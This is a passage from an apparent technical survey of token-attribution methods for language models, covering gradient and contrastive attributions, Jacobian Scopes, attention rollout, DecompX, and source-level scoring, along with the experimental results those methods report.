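Surprisingly, log-probability and probability (last row) agree least, even though they always rise and fall together. Nguyen explains that the probability's gradient is the log-probability's gradient multiplied by the probability itself. That can't be the full explanation, because at a single input this multiplies every input token's gradient by the same number. Plain gradients of the two scores therefore rank the input tokens identically, whether one takes norms or signed products. Erasing one token at a time also gives identical rankings, since a lower remaining probability means a larger fall on either scale.

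Integrated Gradients separates the two scores because the probability changes along the path. Let $g_t(\alpha)$ be the gradient of the log-probability at position $\alpha$ on the path. With a zero baseline, the token's scores are

$$x_t\cdot\int_0^1 g_t(\alpha)\,d\alpha \quad\text{for } \log p_c, \qquad x_t\cdot\int_0^1 p_c(\alpha)\,g_t(\alpha)\,d\alpha \quad\text{for } p_c .$$

Suppose the token's probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.01 on the first half of the path and to 0.9 on the second. The log-probability rises by 6.9 on the first half and 4.5 on the second, so the first half supplies 61% of the total that the attribution divides among the tokens. The first half supplies only 1% of the rise in probability. If different tokens drive the two halves, attributions of the log-probability and the probability will disagree about which tokens mattered.

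Numerical error may account for part of the disagreement. On this model the experts change along the path, and the scores don't sum to the actual change in the logit, as they should. Over 60 questions, the median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Nguyen doesn't report how well two runs for the same score agree at different step counts, which would show how much disagreement to expect from numerical error alone. The rankings do contain information, though, since they beat random orders in deletion tests for 91% of the generated tokens.

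Bastings and colleagues provide a cleaner check of the explanation. Switching from the output $f$ of their two-label classifiers to the probability $p=\sigma(f)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, multiplies every gradient for a given input by the same factor, $p(1-p)$. As expected, this didn't change the results for the norms or the signed products. The bare mean's precision on BERT did shift by up to 0.04, but its scores are mostly rounding error, which rescaling changes.

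For Integrated Gradients, switching from $f$ to $p$ should matter only if $p$ changes along the path. On BERT with the mask token as the baseline, $p$ does change, and the switch lowered the precision for single planted tokens from 0.71 to 0.48 on SST2 and from 0.69 to 0.28 on Toxicity. With a zero baseline, BERT's output stays constant along the path, and the switch had no effect.

In a sigmoid classifier, $f$ is the log-odds of one label against the other, so it is already a contrast, and adding a function to it would change the predictions. These experiments therefore don't show that a raw logit is a safe target in a language model.

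### Explaining one token instead of another

Yin and Neubig developed contrastive explanations for language models because a next-token prediction settles many things at once, including the word's part of speech, tense, number and meaning. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction. Here that token is "from", which rules out most words that aren't "-ing" verbs. When they instead explained why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", "dog" stood out. When the alternative, called the foil, was "walking", "stop" stood out. The rows for "barking" and "crying" presumably share a part that marks them as "-ing" verbs, and subtracting one row from the other removes it.

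Yin and Neubig tested this more widely on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical respect. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" makes "themselves" correct and "herself" wrong. They wrote rules to find the decisive word in 12 types of pair and checked how highly each method ranked it on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two older generative models. Contrastive scores generally ranked it higher than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random ones. This advantage tended to grow with the distance between the decisive word and the prediction.

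The test somewhat favours contrasts, because each pair of words differs in exactly the feature that the decisive word controls. It also assumes that the models relied on the word a grammarian would pick, which a faithfulness test would have to establish.

In a second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two candidate words and guessed which word GPT-2 had given a higher probability. GPT-2's prediction was correct in half of the cases.

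| Explanation shown | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% |

The advantage of contrastive explanations is small, although Yin and Neubig report that it is statistically significant in a statistical model that accounts for differences between participants and word pairs. The gains are 1.6 and 1.5 percentage points, while a simple comparison of two percentages, with about 800 answers per condition, has a standard error of about 2.4 points. When the language model was wrong, the case that matters most for debugging, participants did little better than chance even with a contrastive explanation.

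The map for a contrast can change with the choice of foil. Yin and Neubig computed maps for common target words against 10,000 foils and grouped the foils whose maps were similar. With "he" as the target, "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" fell into one group. With a singular noun as the target, one group consisted of plural nouns. An analyst can therefore often replace a foil with a grammatically similar one without changing the explanation much, but switching to another kind of foil means explaining a different kind of contrast.

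Eberle and colleagues found little support for the argument, sometimes made for contrastive explanations, that people naturally explain things by contrast. They asked some annotators to mark the words that showed why a biography described, say, a nurse, and others to mark the words that showed why it described a nurse rather than a physician. Annotators marked fewer words for the contrastive question, 4 on average instead of 8, but they agreed across the two groups about as well as within each group. The models' contrastive and ordinary maps also matched the human annotations equally well. The case for contrasts in language models rests on the mathematics of the logits and on the question an analyst wants to answer.

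Finding a suitable foil is hard outside constructed examples. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on instruction following, mathematics, coding and agent tasks. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the model went wrong and an alternative that led to a correct answer when substituted. The wrong token's logit also had to exceed the alternative's by more than 1. Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, ranging from 17% for agent tasks to 41% for mathematics.

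For those failures, Tan and colleagues used a version of LRP that gives each token a signed share of the logit difference. In one case a user had forbidden commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma where " and" would have been right. The word "commas" in the instruction had no negative score, meaning that it did not count against the comma. In the larger Qwen3-4B, it clearly did. Tan and colleagues judged that the input scores alone were enough to identify the problem in most of the clean cases on three of the four tests, but that many mathematical errors stayed unexplained even after they traced the scores through the layers. These are human judgements about whether a map makes sense, but they have some causal support, because masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to overturn the model's preference for the wrong token.

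Scaling attributions before subtracting them can change a contrast. For Integrated Gradients, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh scale the attribution for each label to length 1 and then subtract. Subtracting the unscaled attributions would give exactly the attribution of the logit difference, because the method is linear, but scaling first loses this equality. In the worked example, the signed products are (3, −6, 2) for A and (12, −4, −2) for B. Subtracting them gives the correct contrastive scores of −9, −2 and 4. Scaling first gives −0.51, −0.55 and 0.44, which reverses the order of tokens 1 and 2. On the fine-tuned model, Integrated Gradients stayed within two points of random masking in all nine of their tests. The scaling may have contributed to that, as may their use of only five integration steps.

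### Attributing the whole distribution

Sometimes no single token or pair of tokens captures what an analyst wants to explain, as in translation, where several wordings may be equally good. Liu and colleagues define three scores in *Jacobian Scopes*, each the L2 norm of the gradient along a different output direction. Semantic Scope uses the target token's row $w_c$, so it is the gradient norm of a raw logit. Fisher Scope uses the direction that changes the predicted distribution most, and Temperature Scope uses the direction of the hidden state itself.

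Fisher Scope starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If $p$ is the original prediction and $q$ the prediction after a nudge,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose the nudge changes each logit by a small amount $e_i$. Then $q_i=p_i\exp(e_i)/\sum_j p_j\exp(e_j)$, and substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\sum_j p_j\exp(e_j)-\sum_i p_ie_i\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}_p(e).$$

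For small logit changes, the divergence is approximately half the variance of those changes under the predicted probabilities. The first-order terms cancel, so the gradient at the original input is zero and an ordinary gradient attribution would give every token a score of zero. Raising all logits equally also has no effect on the divergence, because the changes have no variance.

If the hidden state moves by $\delta y$, the logits change by $W\delta y$, and the divergence becomes $\tfrac12\,\delta y^{\top}F\,\delta y$ with

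$$F=W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W=\sum_j p_j\,(w_j-\bar w)(w_j-\bar w)^{\top}.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. A nudge $\delta$ to token $t$'s embedding moves the hidden state by about $J_t\delta$, so the divergence is about $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}J_t^{\top}FJ_t\,\delta$. Liu and colleagues show that this is exact to second order. The network's curvature adds no second-order term because it is multiplied by the first derivative of the divergence, which is zero at $\delta=0$.

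Averaged over random nudges of a fixed small length, the divergence is proportional to

$$\mathrm{tr}(J_t^{\top}FJ_t)=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\|u_i^{\top}J_t\|^2=\sum_j p_j\,\|(w_j-\bar w)^{\top}J_t\|^2 ,$$

where $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $F$, largest first. The last form connects this total to the earlier table. It is the average squared gradient norm of a log-probability, over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions.

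Computing the total takes many backward passes, so Fisher Scope keeps only the first eigenvector and scores each token by $\|u_1^{\top}J_t\|$. On Llama 3.2 1B, the first eigenvalue accounted for about 37% of the sum of all eigenvalues on average, and the first ten for about 65%. Using up to 256 eigenvectors improved results on a deletion test only slightly.

The discarded part can still contain the distinction an analyst needs. In the earlier example, "Sure", "Here" and "Sorry" have probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. If their rows are perpendicular and equally long, the first eigenvector is the contrast between "Sure" and "Here", with 77% of the total. A prompt token that raises both equally at the expense of "Sorry" then gets a Fisher score of zero, although it makes the model more likely to comply. The direction also has no natural sign, because $-u_1$ is just as valid an eigenvector as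 $u_1$, so a signed product along it would not show what a token favours.

Temperature Scope is meant to explain confidence. The hidden state can be written as $y=\|y\|\,\hat y$, where $\hat y$ has length 1, so the logits are $z=\|y\|\,W\hat y$. If $\hat y$ stays the same, a longer hidden state spreads the logits apart and makes the distribution sharper. Liu and colleagues therefore set $v=\hat y$, which makes the score the gradient norm of $\|y\|$. They prove that when $\hat y$ is fixed, entropy, which measures the prediction's uncertainty, falls as $\|y\|$ grows. But changing an input token usually changes $\hat y$ too, which can alter the entropy just as much.

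### The three directions on the same map

In the worked example, the hidden state is (2, 1) and there are only two outputs, so the Fisher matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Fisher Scope gives the contrastive gradient norms divided by $\sqrt2$, so the two rankings are the same.

| Token | Semantic (logit of A) | A − B | Fisher | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
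| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.12 | 2.68 |
| 2 | **3** | 1 | 0.71 | **3.58** |
| 3 | 2 | **4** | **2.83** | 0.89 |

Temperature Scope ranks the tokens 2-1-3, the reverse of Fisher Scope, and puts the decisive token last. This happens because 90% of the squared length of (2, 1) lies along (1, 1), the direction that raises both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Confidence and choice still depend on the same tokens. With two outputs, the entropy depends only on the gap between the logits, so its gradient ranks the tokens 3-1-2, as the contrast does.

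Normalisation also complicates the Temperature score. *Jacobian Scopes* uses the hidden state $y$ after the final normalisation, which in Llama gives every vector the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The length of $y$ therefore varies only because those constants differ. If they were all equal, every token would have a Temperature score of zero, as happens in the worked example once we divide the two numbers by their root mean square.

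An analyst who wants to explain entropy can differentiate it directly, which also takes one backward pass. The output direction is

$$v=-\sum_j p_j\,(z_j-\bar z)\,w_j,\qquad \bar z=\sum_j p_jz_j .$$

Its weights sum to zero, so a vector common to all the rows cancels.

Liu and colleagues show that the three Scopes give different attributions when Llama 3.2 continues a series of numbers. They wrote the values of the Lorenz system, a chaotic model from atmospheric science, as two-digit numbers and had Llama predict the next one. The prediction was a bell-shaped distribution over about 20 numbers, and the correct one was 84. Semantic Scope highlighted the inputs that affected the logit of "84", without taking neighbouring numbers into account. Fisher Scope gave weak scores to the early part of the series. Temperature Scope highlighted earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one, which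 fits a theory that language models forecast by finding a similar pattern and copying what followed.

They take this as evidence that Temperature Scope suits numerical forecasts best. They don't report a deletion test for this task, so their evidence is that the map looks plausible and agrees with the theory. They attribute Fisher Scope's weak early scores to its coverage of the whole vocabulary, including tokens that aren't numbers. This is doubtful because the Fisher matrix weights every token by its probability, so unlikely tokens hardly affect it. The first eigenvector may instead mostly shift the peak up or down, while the Temperature direction affects its width. In that case the two maps would measure different things, and neither would be wrong.

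### Deletion results on six models

Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a story passage) and on German-to-English translation, with 1,000 passages each. They zeroed the embeddings of the top-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table gives the average fall, so higher is better. "Best baseline" is the better of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, both computed for the correct word's logit and reduced with an L2 norm.

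| Model and task | Random | Best baseline | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | 0.26 | 1.28 | 1.30 | **1.32** | **1.32** |
| Llama 3.2 1B, translation | 0.30 | 1.04 | 1.06 | **1.09** | 1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | 0.23 | 1.12 | 1.16 | **1.17** | **1.17** |
| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | **0.80** |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | 0.35 | 1.72 | 1.68 | **1.86** | 1.77 |
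| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | 0.25 | 1.36 | 1.24 | **1.38** | **1.38** |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.39 | 1.34 | **1.55** | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 0.20 | 1.12 | 1.01 | **1.20** | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA | 0.42 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.66 | **1.67** |
| Gemma 3 1B, translation | 0.41 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.29 | **1.39** |
| Gemma 3 4B, LAMBADA | 0.29 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.78 | **1.81** |
| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 0.18 | **1.34** | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

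The best Scope significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of the 12 settings. The comparison for Qwen2.5 1.5B on translation was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients clearly won in the last row. The ten winning margins range from 0.029 to 0.162, or 4% to 15% of the distance between random deletion and the best baseline. Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes and the best of two baselines from the same results they then tested, which slightly favors the Scopes.

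The comparison among the Scopes is more direct evidence about the choice of direction because all three use the same norm. Fisher Scope did better than Semantic Scope in every row, and Temperature Scope did better in eight. Only Semantic Scope uses information about which word is correct, and the test measures only that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones the likely predictions depend on most.

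Semantic Scope may also have done worse because it uses raw logits. The test measures a log-probability, whose direction is $w_c-\bar w$, but Semantic Scope uses $w_c$. Any component common to all the rows adds noise to Semantic Scope but cancels out of Fisher Scope. The natural target-specific method to compare with Fisher Scope would have been a norm of the log-probability's gradient, which the comparison doesn't include. The common component can't explain the whole difference, because it doesn't cancel out of Temperature Scope either, and Temperature Scope did about as well as Fisher Scope.

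The results also depend on how one deletes a token. When Liu and colleagues inserted padding tokens instead of zeros, a Scope had the best or joint-best average in all 12 settings, and its lead over the baselines grew on Qwen2.5 3B with LAMBADA, where the scores were 2.24 and 1.81. But on Gemma 3 1B, the Scopes and baselines all scored 0.80 or 0.81 on LAMBADA, compared with 0.63 for random deletion, and between 1.02 and 1.04 on translation, compared with 0.85. Choosing a different direction made almost no difference there, nor did choosing between a gradient norm and gradient times input.

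Scoring only the correct next word also doesn't test whether Fisher Scope finds the tokens that shape the whole predicted distribution, which is its main purpose. Removing a token can shift probability among several wrong words, which changes the distribution but may not change the score. Measuring the KL divergence between the predictions before and after deletion would capture such shifts. For a contrast, the matching measure is the change in the difference between the two logits, as in Yin and Neubig's erasure score.

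## When the reduction is applied: layers, long answers and groups of tokens

An analyst has to decide when to reduce vectors to numbers, as well as how. The analyst can do this in every layer or once after the last layer, for each word of an answer or for the whole answer, and for single tokens or whole sentences. The reduction discards direction, so afterwards the analyst can't distinguish effects that pointed in different directions.

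### Reducing in every layer

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, works with scalars from the start. For each layer, it averages the attention weights over all heads into a matrix $W_\ell$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that position $i$ puts on position $j$. Each layer also carries a position's own vector forward, and rollout gives this connection half of the credit:

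$$A_\ell=\tfrac12W_\ell+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=A_L\,A_{L-1}\cdots A_1 .$$

The entry of $R$ for position $i$ and token $t$ is the product of the weights along each path from the token to the position, summed over all paths.

Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared attention scores with the effect of replacing each token with an unknown-word token. The last layer's raw attention had a Spearman correlation of 0.29 with that effect, and rollout had 0.71. When they compared the scores with input gradients on a small BERT variant trained on SST2, raw attention had a correlation of 0.09 and rollout only 0.13.

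They also warn that rollout favours early tokens in models that process text from left to right. Even if three positions each spread their attention evenly over themselves and everything before them, after 30 layers rollout gives the first token more than 99.9% of the credit for the third position. This happens because the first position can attend only to itself, so any credit that reaches it stays there.

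Later methods kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) uses the norm of the vector that each position contributes to another, including the effect of both normalisation steps in a layer. ALTI instead uses the distance between that vector and the layer's output. On BERT, GlobEnc had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.78 with gradient times input on three datasets, compared with −0.24 to 0.13 for rollout of attention weights. But the gradient scores were L2 norms, so the test compares only unsigned scores.

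It is also sensitive to small choices. Leaving out the second normalisation changed the correlation on SST2 from 0.77 to −0.21, and leaving out both normalisations gave 0.73. When Ferrando and colleagues added the second normalisation to ALTI, the deletion results barely changed. In their deletion test with BERT on SST2, the predicted class's probability fell by 0.074 with rollout, 0.174 with GlobEnc, 0.199 with the L2 norm of gradient times input and 0.317 with ALTI.

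Reducing in every layer can lose the information needed to rank tokens correctly. Suppose that after one layer a position has the vector (3, 1), with (3, 0) from token 1 and (0, 1) from token 2. The next layer keeps only the second coordinate, so its output is (0, 1), which came entirely from token 2. A method that takes norms in each layer gives token 1 three quarters of the credit after the first layer. The second layer's matrix can only pass these shares on, so token 1 still ranks first.

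### Carrying vectors to the end

DecompX avoids this loss by keeping a separate vector $c_{i,t}$ for every position $i$ and input token $t$ in every layer. Attention adds $\sum_h\sum_j\alpha^h_{ij}W^hc_{j,t}$ to $c_{i,t}$, where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the weight in head $h$ and $W^h$ is the head's linear map. These vectors then pass through normalisation, with the divisor held constant, and through the feedforward network, with straight lines in place of the activation function. BERT's classification head, which reads only the first position, is also a small feedforward network, so DecompX uses the same straight-line replacement there and gives each token one signed number per class.

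Modarressi and colleagues divide each bias vector among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product of the bias with each token's part. With the biases included, the scores for a class add up to its logit, so subtracting one class's scores from another's gives a contrastive attribution without another run. Leaving out the biases hardly changed the deletion results, but in a published example it moved the zero point and so changed which tokens seemed to oppose the label. The sign of a DecompX score therefore depends partly on how the analyst divides the biases.

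Keeping the vectors takes more memory than keeping a rollout matrix. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and vectors of 3,072 numbers, one layer requires storing about 3 billion numbers, compared with 1 million for the matrix.

To test faithfulness, Modarressi and colleagues replaced the top-ranked tokens with BERT's mask token and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell, averaged over masking proportions. HateXplain is a hate-speech dataset. "With feed-forward" means they added the feedforward networks, which the original GlobEnc leaves out. Both gradient methods use an L2 norm.

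| Method | Reduction | SST2 | MultiNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | norm in every layer | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward | norm in every layer | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | distance in every layer | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | norm at the input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | norm at the input | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
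| DecompX without classification head | norm at the end | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | class score at the end | **0.627** | **0.703** | **0.453** | **0.612** |

DecompX also did best at finding tokens that are sufficient for the prediction. When Modarressi and colleagues kept only the 10% of tokens it ranked highest on SST2, accuracy fell by 2.6 points from 92.9%. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points with the next best layer-based method and by 15.6 with the best gradient method.

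The row without the classification head lets us separate two changes. The first is taking the norm once at the end instead of at every layer, which is roughly the step from GlobEnc with feed-forward to DecompX without its head. This changed the score by −0.04, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03. Adding the head then raised it by 0.34, 0.11, 0.07 and 0.18. Most of the improvement therefore came from projecting onto a class, which requires keeping the vectors until the end. The head also restores the sign, so the ablation can't separate the effect of direction from that of sign. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their class scores would have separated the two.

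### Why some maps are the same for every output

Rollout and GlobEnc, like ALTI, leave out the classifier's weights. Swapping the weights for "positive" and "negative" would reverse every prediction but leave all three maps unchanged. A language model computes the logits of both "Sure" and "Sorry" from the same final hidden state, so such a map can't show which tokens favoured one over the other.

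Taking the norm only at the end has the same limitation. In the worked example, ranking the tokens by the length of their contribution vectors gives 1-2-3 whether the question is about compliance or refusal. In a MultiNLI example from Modarressi and colleagues, earlier methods highlighted "or bolted" for a text that BERT labelled as entailment, but the class scores showed that these words mattered for "contradiction" instead.

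Bringing in the class earlier can also make a layer-by-layer method class-specific. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines relevance scores for each attention head with gradients, then aggregates the results across layers. The method removes negative contributions along the way, so it loses evidence against the class.

### Where carrying vectors helps and where it doesn't

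Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX only on BERT and RoBERTa. Hong and colleagues carry vectors through generative models in a similar way. On Llama 2 (13 billion parameters), removing the tokens their method ranked highest lowered the probability of the correct answer more than removing the tokens ranked highest by rollout or gradient times input. When they kept only the top-ranked tokens, all the methods did about equally well.

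Because the vectors are available in every layer, Hong and colleagues can project them onto directions other than a logit. They trained a linear classifier to detect untruthful internal states and used its direction to find the prompt tokens that pushed a model toward false answers. With misinformation in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B answered 3% of the questions in one factual test correctly. Masking the tokens they identified raised this to 59%, close to the 61% it scored without the misinformation. An existing method that applies such a classifier to the hidden state at each position reached 16%. A hidden state mixes several tokens, so a suspicious state doesn't show which token is responsible. The existing method still did better in 2 of 12 combinations of model and test.

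Both approaches can have problems on image models. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found in *SkipPLUS* that multiplying small scores over many layers can shrink them almost to zero. On one vision transformer, ALTI's maps were nearly all zeros and did worse than a random ranking. DecompX doesn't multiply scores this way, but its maps were noisy when it started from the first layer. Starting from a later layer helped, and adding up the maps from every starting layer in the second half of the network worked better still.

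However, starting at a later layer changes what the scores measure. By the middle of a network, the vector at a position already contains information from other positions, so its score isn't the score of the original input at that position. Mehri and colleagues leave text models to future work.

### One score for a long answer

Let $g_t^{(k)}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of answer token $k$ with respect to input token $t$. Added up over $k$, these gradients give the gradient for the whole answer. An analyst can add the gradients and then take the norm, or take the norms and then add them:

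$$\Big\|\sum_k g_t^{(k)}\Big\|\;\le\;\sum_k\big\|g_t^{(k)}\big\| .$$

The two can rank tokens in opposite orders, even for an answer of two tokens:

| Input token | Gradient, first answer token | Gradient, second answer token | Norm of the sum | Sum of the norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | (−3, 0) | 1 | **7** |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | **4** | 4 |

Any small change to input token 1 that makes the first answer token more likely makes the second less likely, so the effects on the whole answer mostly cancel. The sum of the norms does not account for this cancellation, because it gives the largest change possible if the input could be changed separately for each answer token. No single change to the input can achieve that total.

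The gap can grow with the length of the answer. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and one input token has the same gradient, of length 1, for each of them, while another has gradients of length 5 in unrelated directions. The first input token gets 100 by either rule. The second gets 500 from the sum of the norms but only about 50 from the norm of the sum. The norm of the sum also takes less computation, since it needs one backward pass for the whole answer instead of one per answer token. Signed products avoid the problem because they give the same total in either order.

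Published methods differ in when they apply the reduction. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) defines its target as the log-probability of the whole span, but computes a score for each output token and adds the scores. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the response fixed and scores it twice, once with the real prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens masked. It then divides the difference among those tokens as signed contributions.

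Opposing effects on different tokens correctly cancel when explaining the probability of the whole answer, but this can hide effects an auditor wants to find. Suppose a phrase in the prompt makes a model more likely to begin with "Sure" and less likely to end with a warning. If the answer contains both, the phrase may have almost no net effect on its log-probability. Explaining the opening and the warning separately would reveal both effects. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that nearby output tokens had similar attributions but that the pattern changed substantially over longer spans, so long answers may need to be split this way more often.

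### When the model's own words take the credit

A generative model reads its earlier output as input for the next token, so that output can receive attribution too. Nguyen gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" puts most of its weight on "Le chien est", which helps predict the next word. If attribution is limited to the prompt, the weight moves to "black".

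Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to measure how the credit divides for OLMoE's short answers to 120 questions. The table gives the average shares of the absolute scores.

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat template | 36% |
| Model's own earlier output | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

Much of the template's share falls on the beginning-of-text marker. The model's own share could be quite different in long answers.

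Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such a map as an explanation of how the prompt led to the output. Suppose a summary contains a made-up fact, and the attribution for it falls mostly on the summary's preceding words. Those words may score highly just because they make the next word predictable, while a misleading passage in the source document supplied the content. A developer who misses this might conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error and try to fix how the model generates text. To find the misleading passage, the developer should hold the summary's earlier words fixed and assign credit only to the document.

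Barring the earlier output from credit also reordered the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and the top five tokens overlapped by 56%. The order changed because of the path that Integrated Gradients follows. Normally, the path takes the embeddings of the earlier output from zero to their real values together with those of the prompt. When Nguyen barred that output, its embeddings kept their real values throughout, so the method averaged gradients over different inputs. A plain gradient norm or gradient times input would leave the prompt's order unchanged, because barring the output would only remove entries from the list. The fallacy can arise with any of these methods, but the 0.63 correlation applies to Integrated Gradients.

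Holding the earlier output fixed has its own drawback. A phrase that led the model to begin with "Sure" gets no credit for a later word that became likely only because of "Sure". Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass this credit back to the prompt. They compute an attribution for every generated token over everything before it, set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to sum to one. With these scores as the rows of a matrix $A$, the total influence over all paths is

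$$A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

Suppose a prompt has tokens $a$ and $b$, and the answer has tokens $u$ and $v$. The influence scores on $u$ are 0.9 from $a$ and 0.1 from $b$. The scores on $v$ are 0.8 from $u$, 0.05 from $a$ and 0.15 from $b$. If only direct influence on $v$ counts, $b$ ranks above $a$. Passing the credit from $u$ back to the prompt tokens reverses the order, because $a$ then scores 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.77 and $b$ scores 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.23.

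Walker and Ewetz report average gains in faithfulness of up to 40% on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. Their method applies rollout across output tokens instead of layers, and it has similar weaknesses. It discards opposing effects because, they say, negative scores would make the totals unstable. It also scales the scores so that every explained answer token has the same total credit to distribute, whether the prompt determined that token or grammar made it almost certain.

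### From tokens to sentences and documents

People often want to know which sentence, document or message in the input mattered. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* calls each of these a source. Its gradient baseline takes the gradient of the whole answer's log-probability, computes the L1 norm for each input token and adds up the norms within each source. The baseline therefore sums gradient vectors across the answer's tokens before reducing them to norms, then sums those norms across the source's tokens.

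Norms are never negative, so adding a token to a source can't lower its total. The sum of the gradients' L2 norms over a source is proportional to the largest change in the score when each token may move by a fixed amount. Longer sources have an advantage because this limit lets them move further in total. If the whole source shares one fixed amount of movement, the largest change is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared norms, which grows more slowly with length.

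The following example has three sources. The first has 40 tokens with scores of size 0.1, half of them negative. The second has 5 tokens with scores of 0.5. The third has one token with a score of 3 and 200 with scores of size 0.01, half of them negative. Only the signed sum uses the signs.

| Rule | 40 weak tokens | 5 moderate tokens | 1 strong token among 200 weak ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of sizes | 4.0 | 2.5 | **5.0** |
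| Mean size | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.02 |
| Root of summed squares | 0.63 | 1.12 | **3.00** |
| Largest size | 0.10 | 0.50 | **3.00** |
| Signed sum | 0 | 2.5 | **3.0** |

The sum of sizes ranks the 40 weak tokens above the 5 moderate ones, although the weak ones have no net effect. The mean corrects this but ranks the third source last, because 200 unimportant tokens dilute the decisive one. A short malicious instruction inside a long web page would be diluted in the same way.

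With a signed sum, small positive and negative scores tend to cancel, so length alone adds little. If the token scores estimate the effects of removing single tokens, and the tokens don't interact much, the sum also estimates the effect of removing the whole source. But a source would score zero if one phrase had a large positive score and another had an equally large negative score, so an analyst should also look at the scores inside each source.

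A higher score for a longer source can be correct, since deleting forty tokens can change an answer more than deleting five. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* tests scores by removing random sets of sources and checking whether the sums of their scores predict the probability of the original answer. Its own method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each attention head from such removals on other texts. A source's score is the sum of the attention its tokens receive, weighted by these coefficients and averaged over the answer. AT2 learns the coefficients with single tokens as sources, but it also works well on sentences.

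AT2 beat the gradient baseline throughout, on Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a small reasoning model. AT2 differs from the baseline in both its influence map and its reduction, so the result doesn't show how much of the baseline's weakness came from summing unsigned scores. Dividing the baseline's scores by the number of tokens in each source would have been an easy first check.

*Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing influence through conversations with AI agents, groups tokens twice. It scores each sentence as a unit, which reduces noise from punctuation and common words, and then gives each message the score of its strongest sentence. A long tool output therefore can't get a high score by accumulating many weak sentences, but it is more likely to contain a sentence that scores high by accident. If an instruction is spread over several sentences, only one of them counts toward the message's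 score.

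## What research on attribution disagreement shows, and what it does not

Two analysts who choose direction, sign, layers and grouping differently often publish different rankings for the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this situation in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They compared whole attribution methods, not reductions of one map, but their results are directly relevant to whether a disagreement means that somebody made a mistake.

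### Six measures of disagreement

Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-one counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top features, 19 when they gave the same feature different signs, 18 when they ordered the top features differently, and 16 when they ordered particular features, such as salary and credit score, differently. Twenty-four ignored differences in the raw scores because the methods use different scales.

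The interviews led to six measures. Four look only at the top $k$ features of each attribution, ranked by the size of their scores:

- Feature agreement is another name for top-$k$ overlap.
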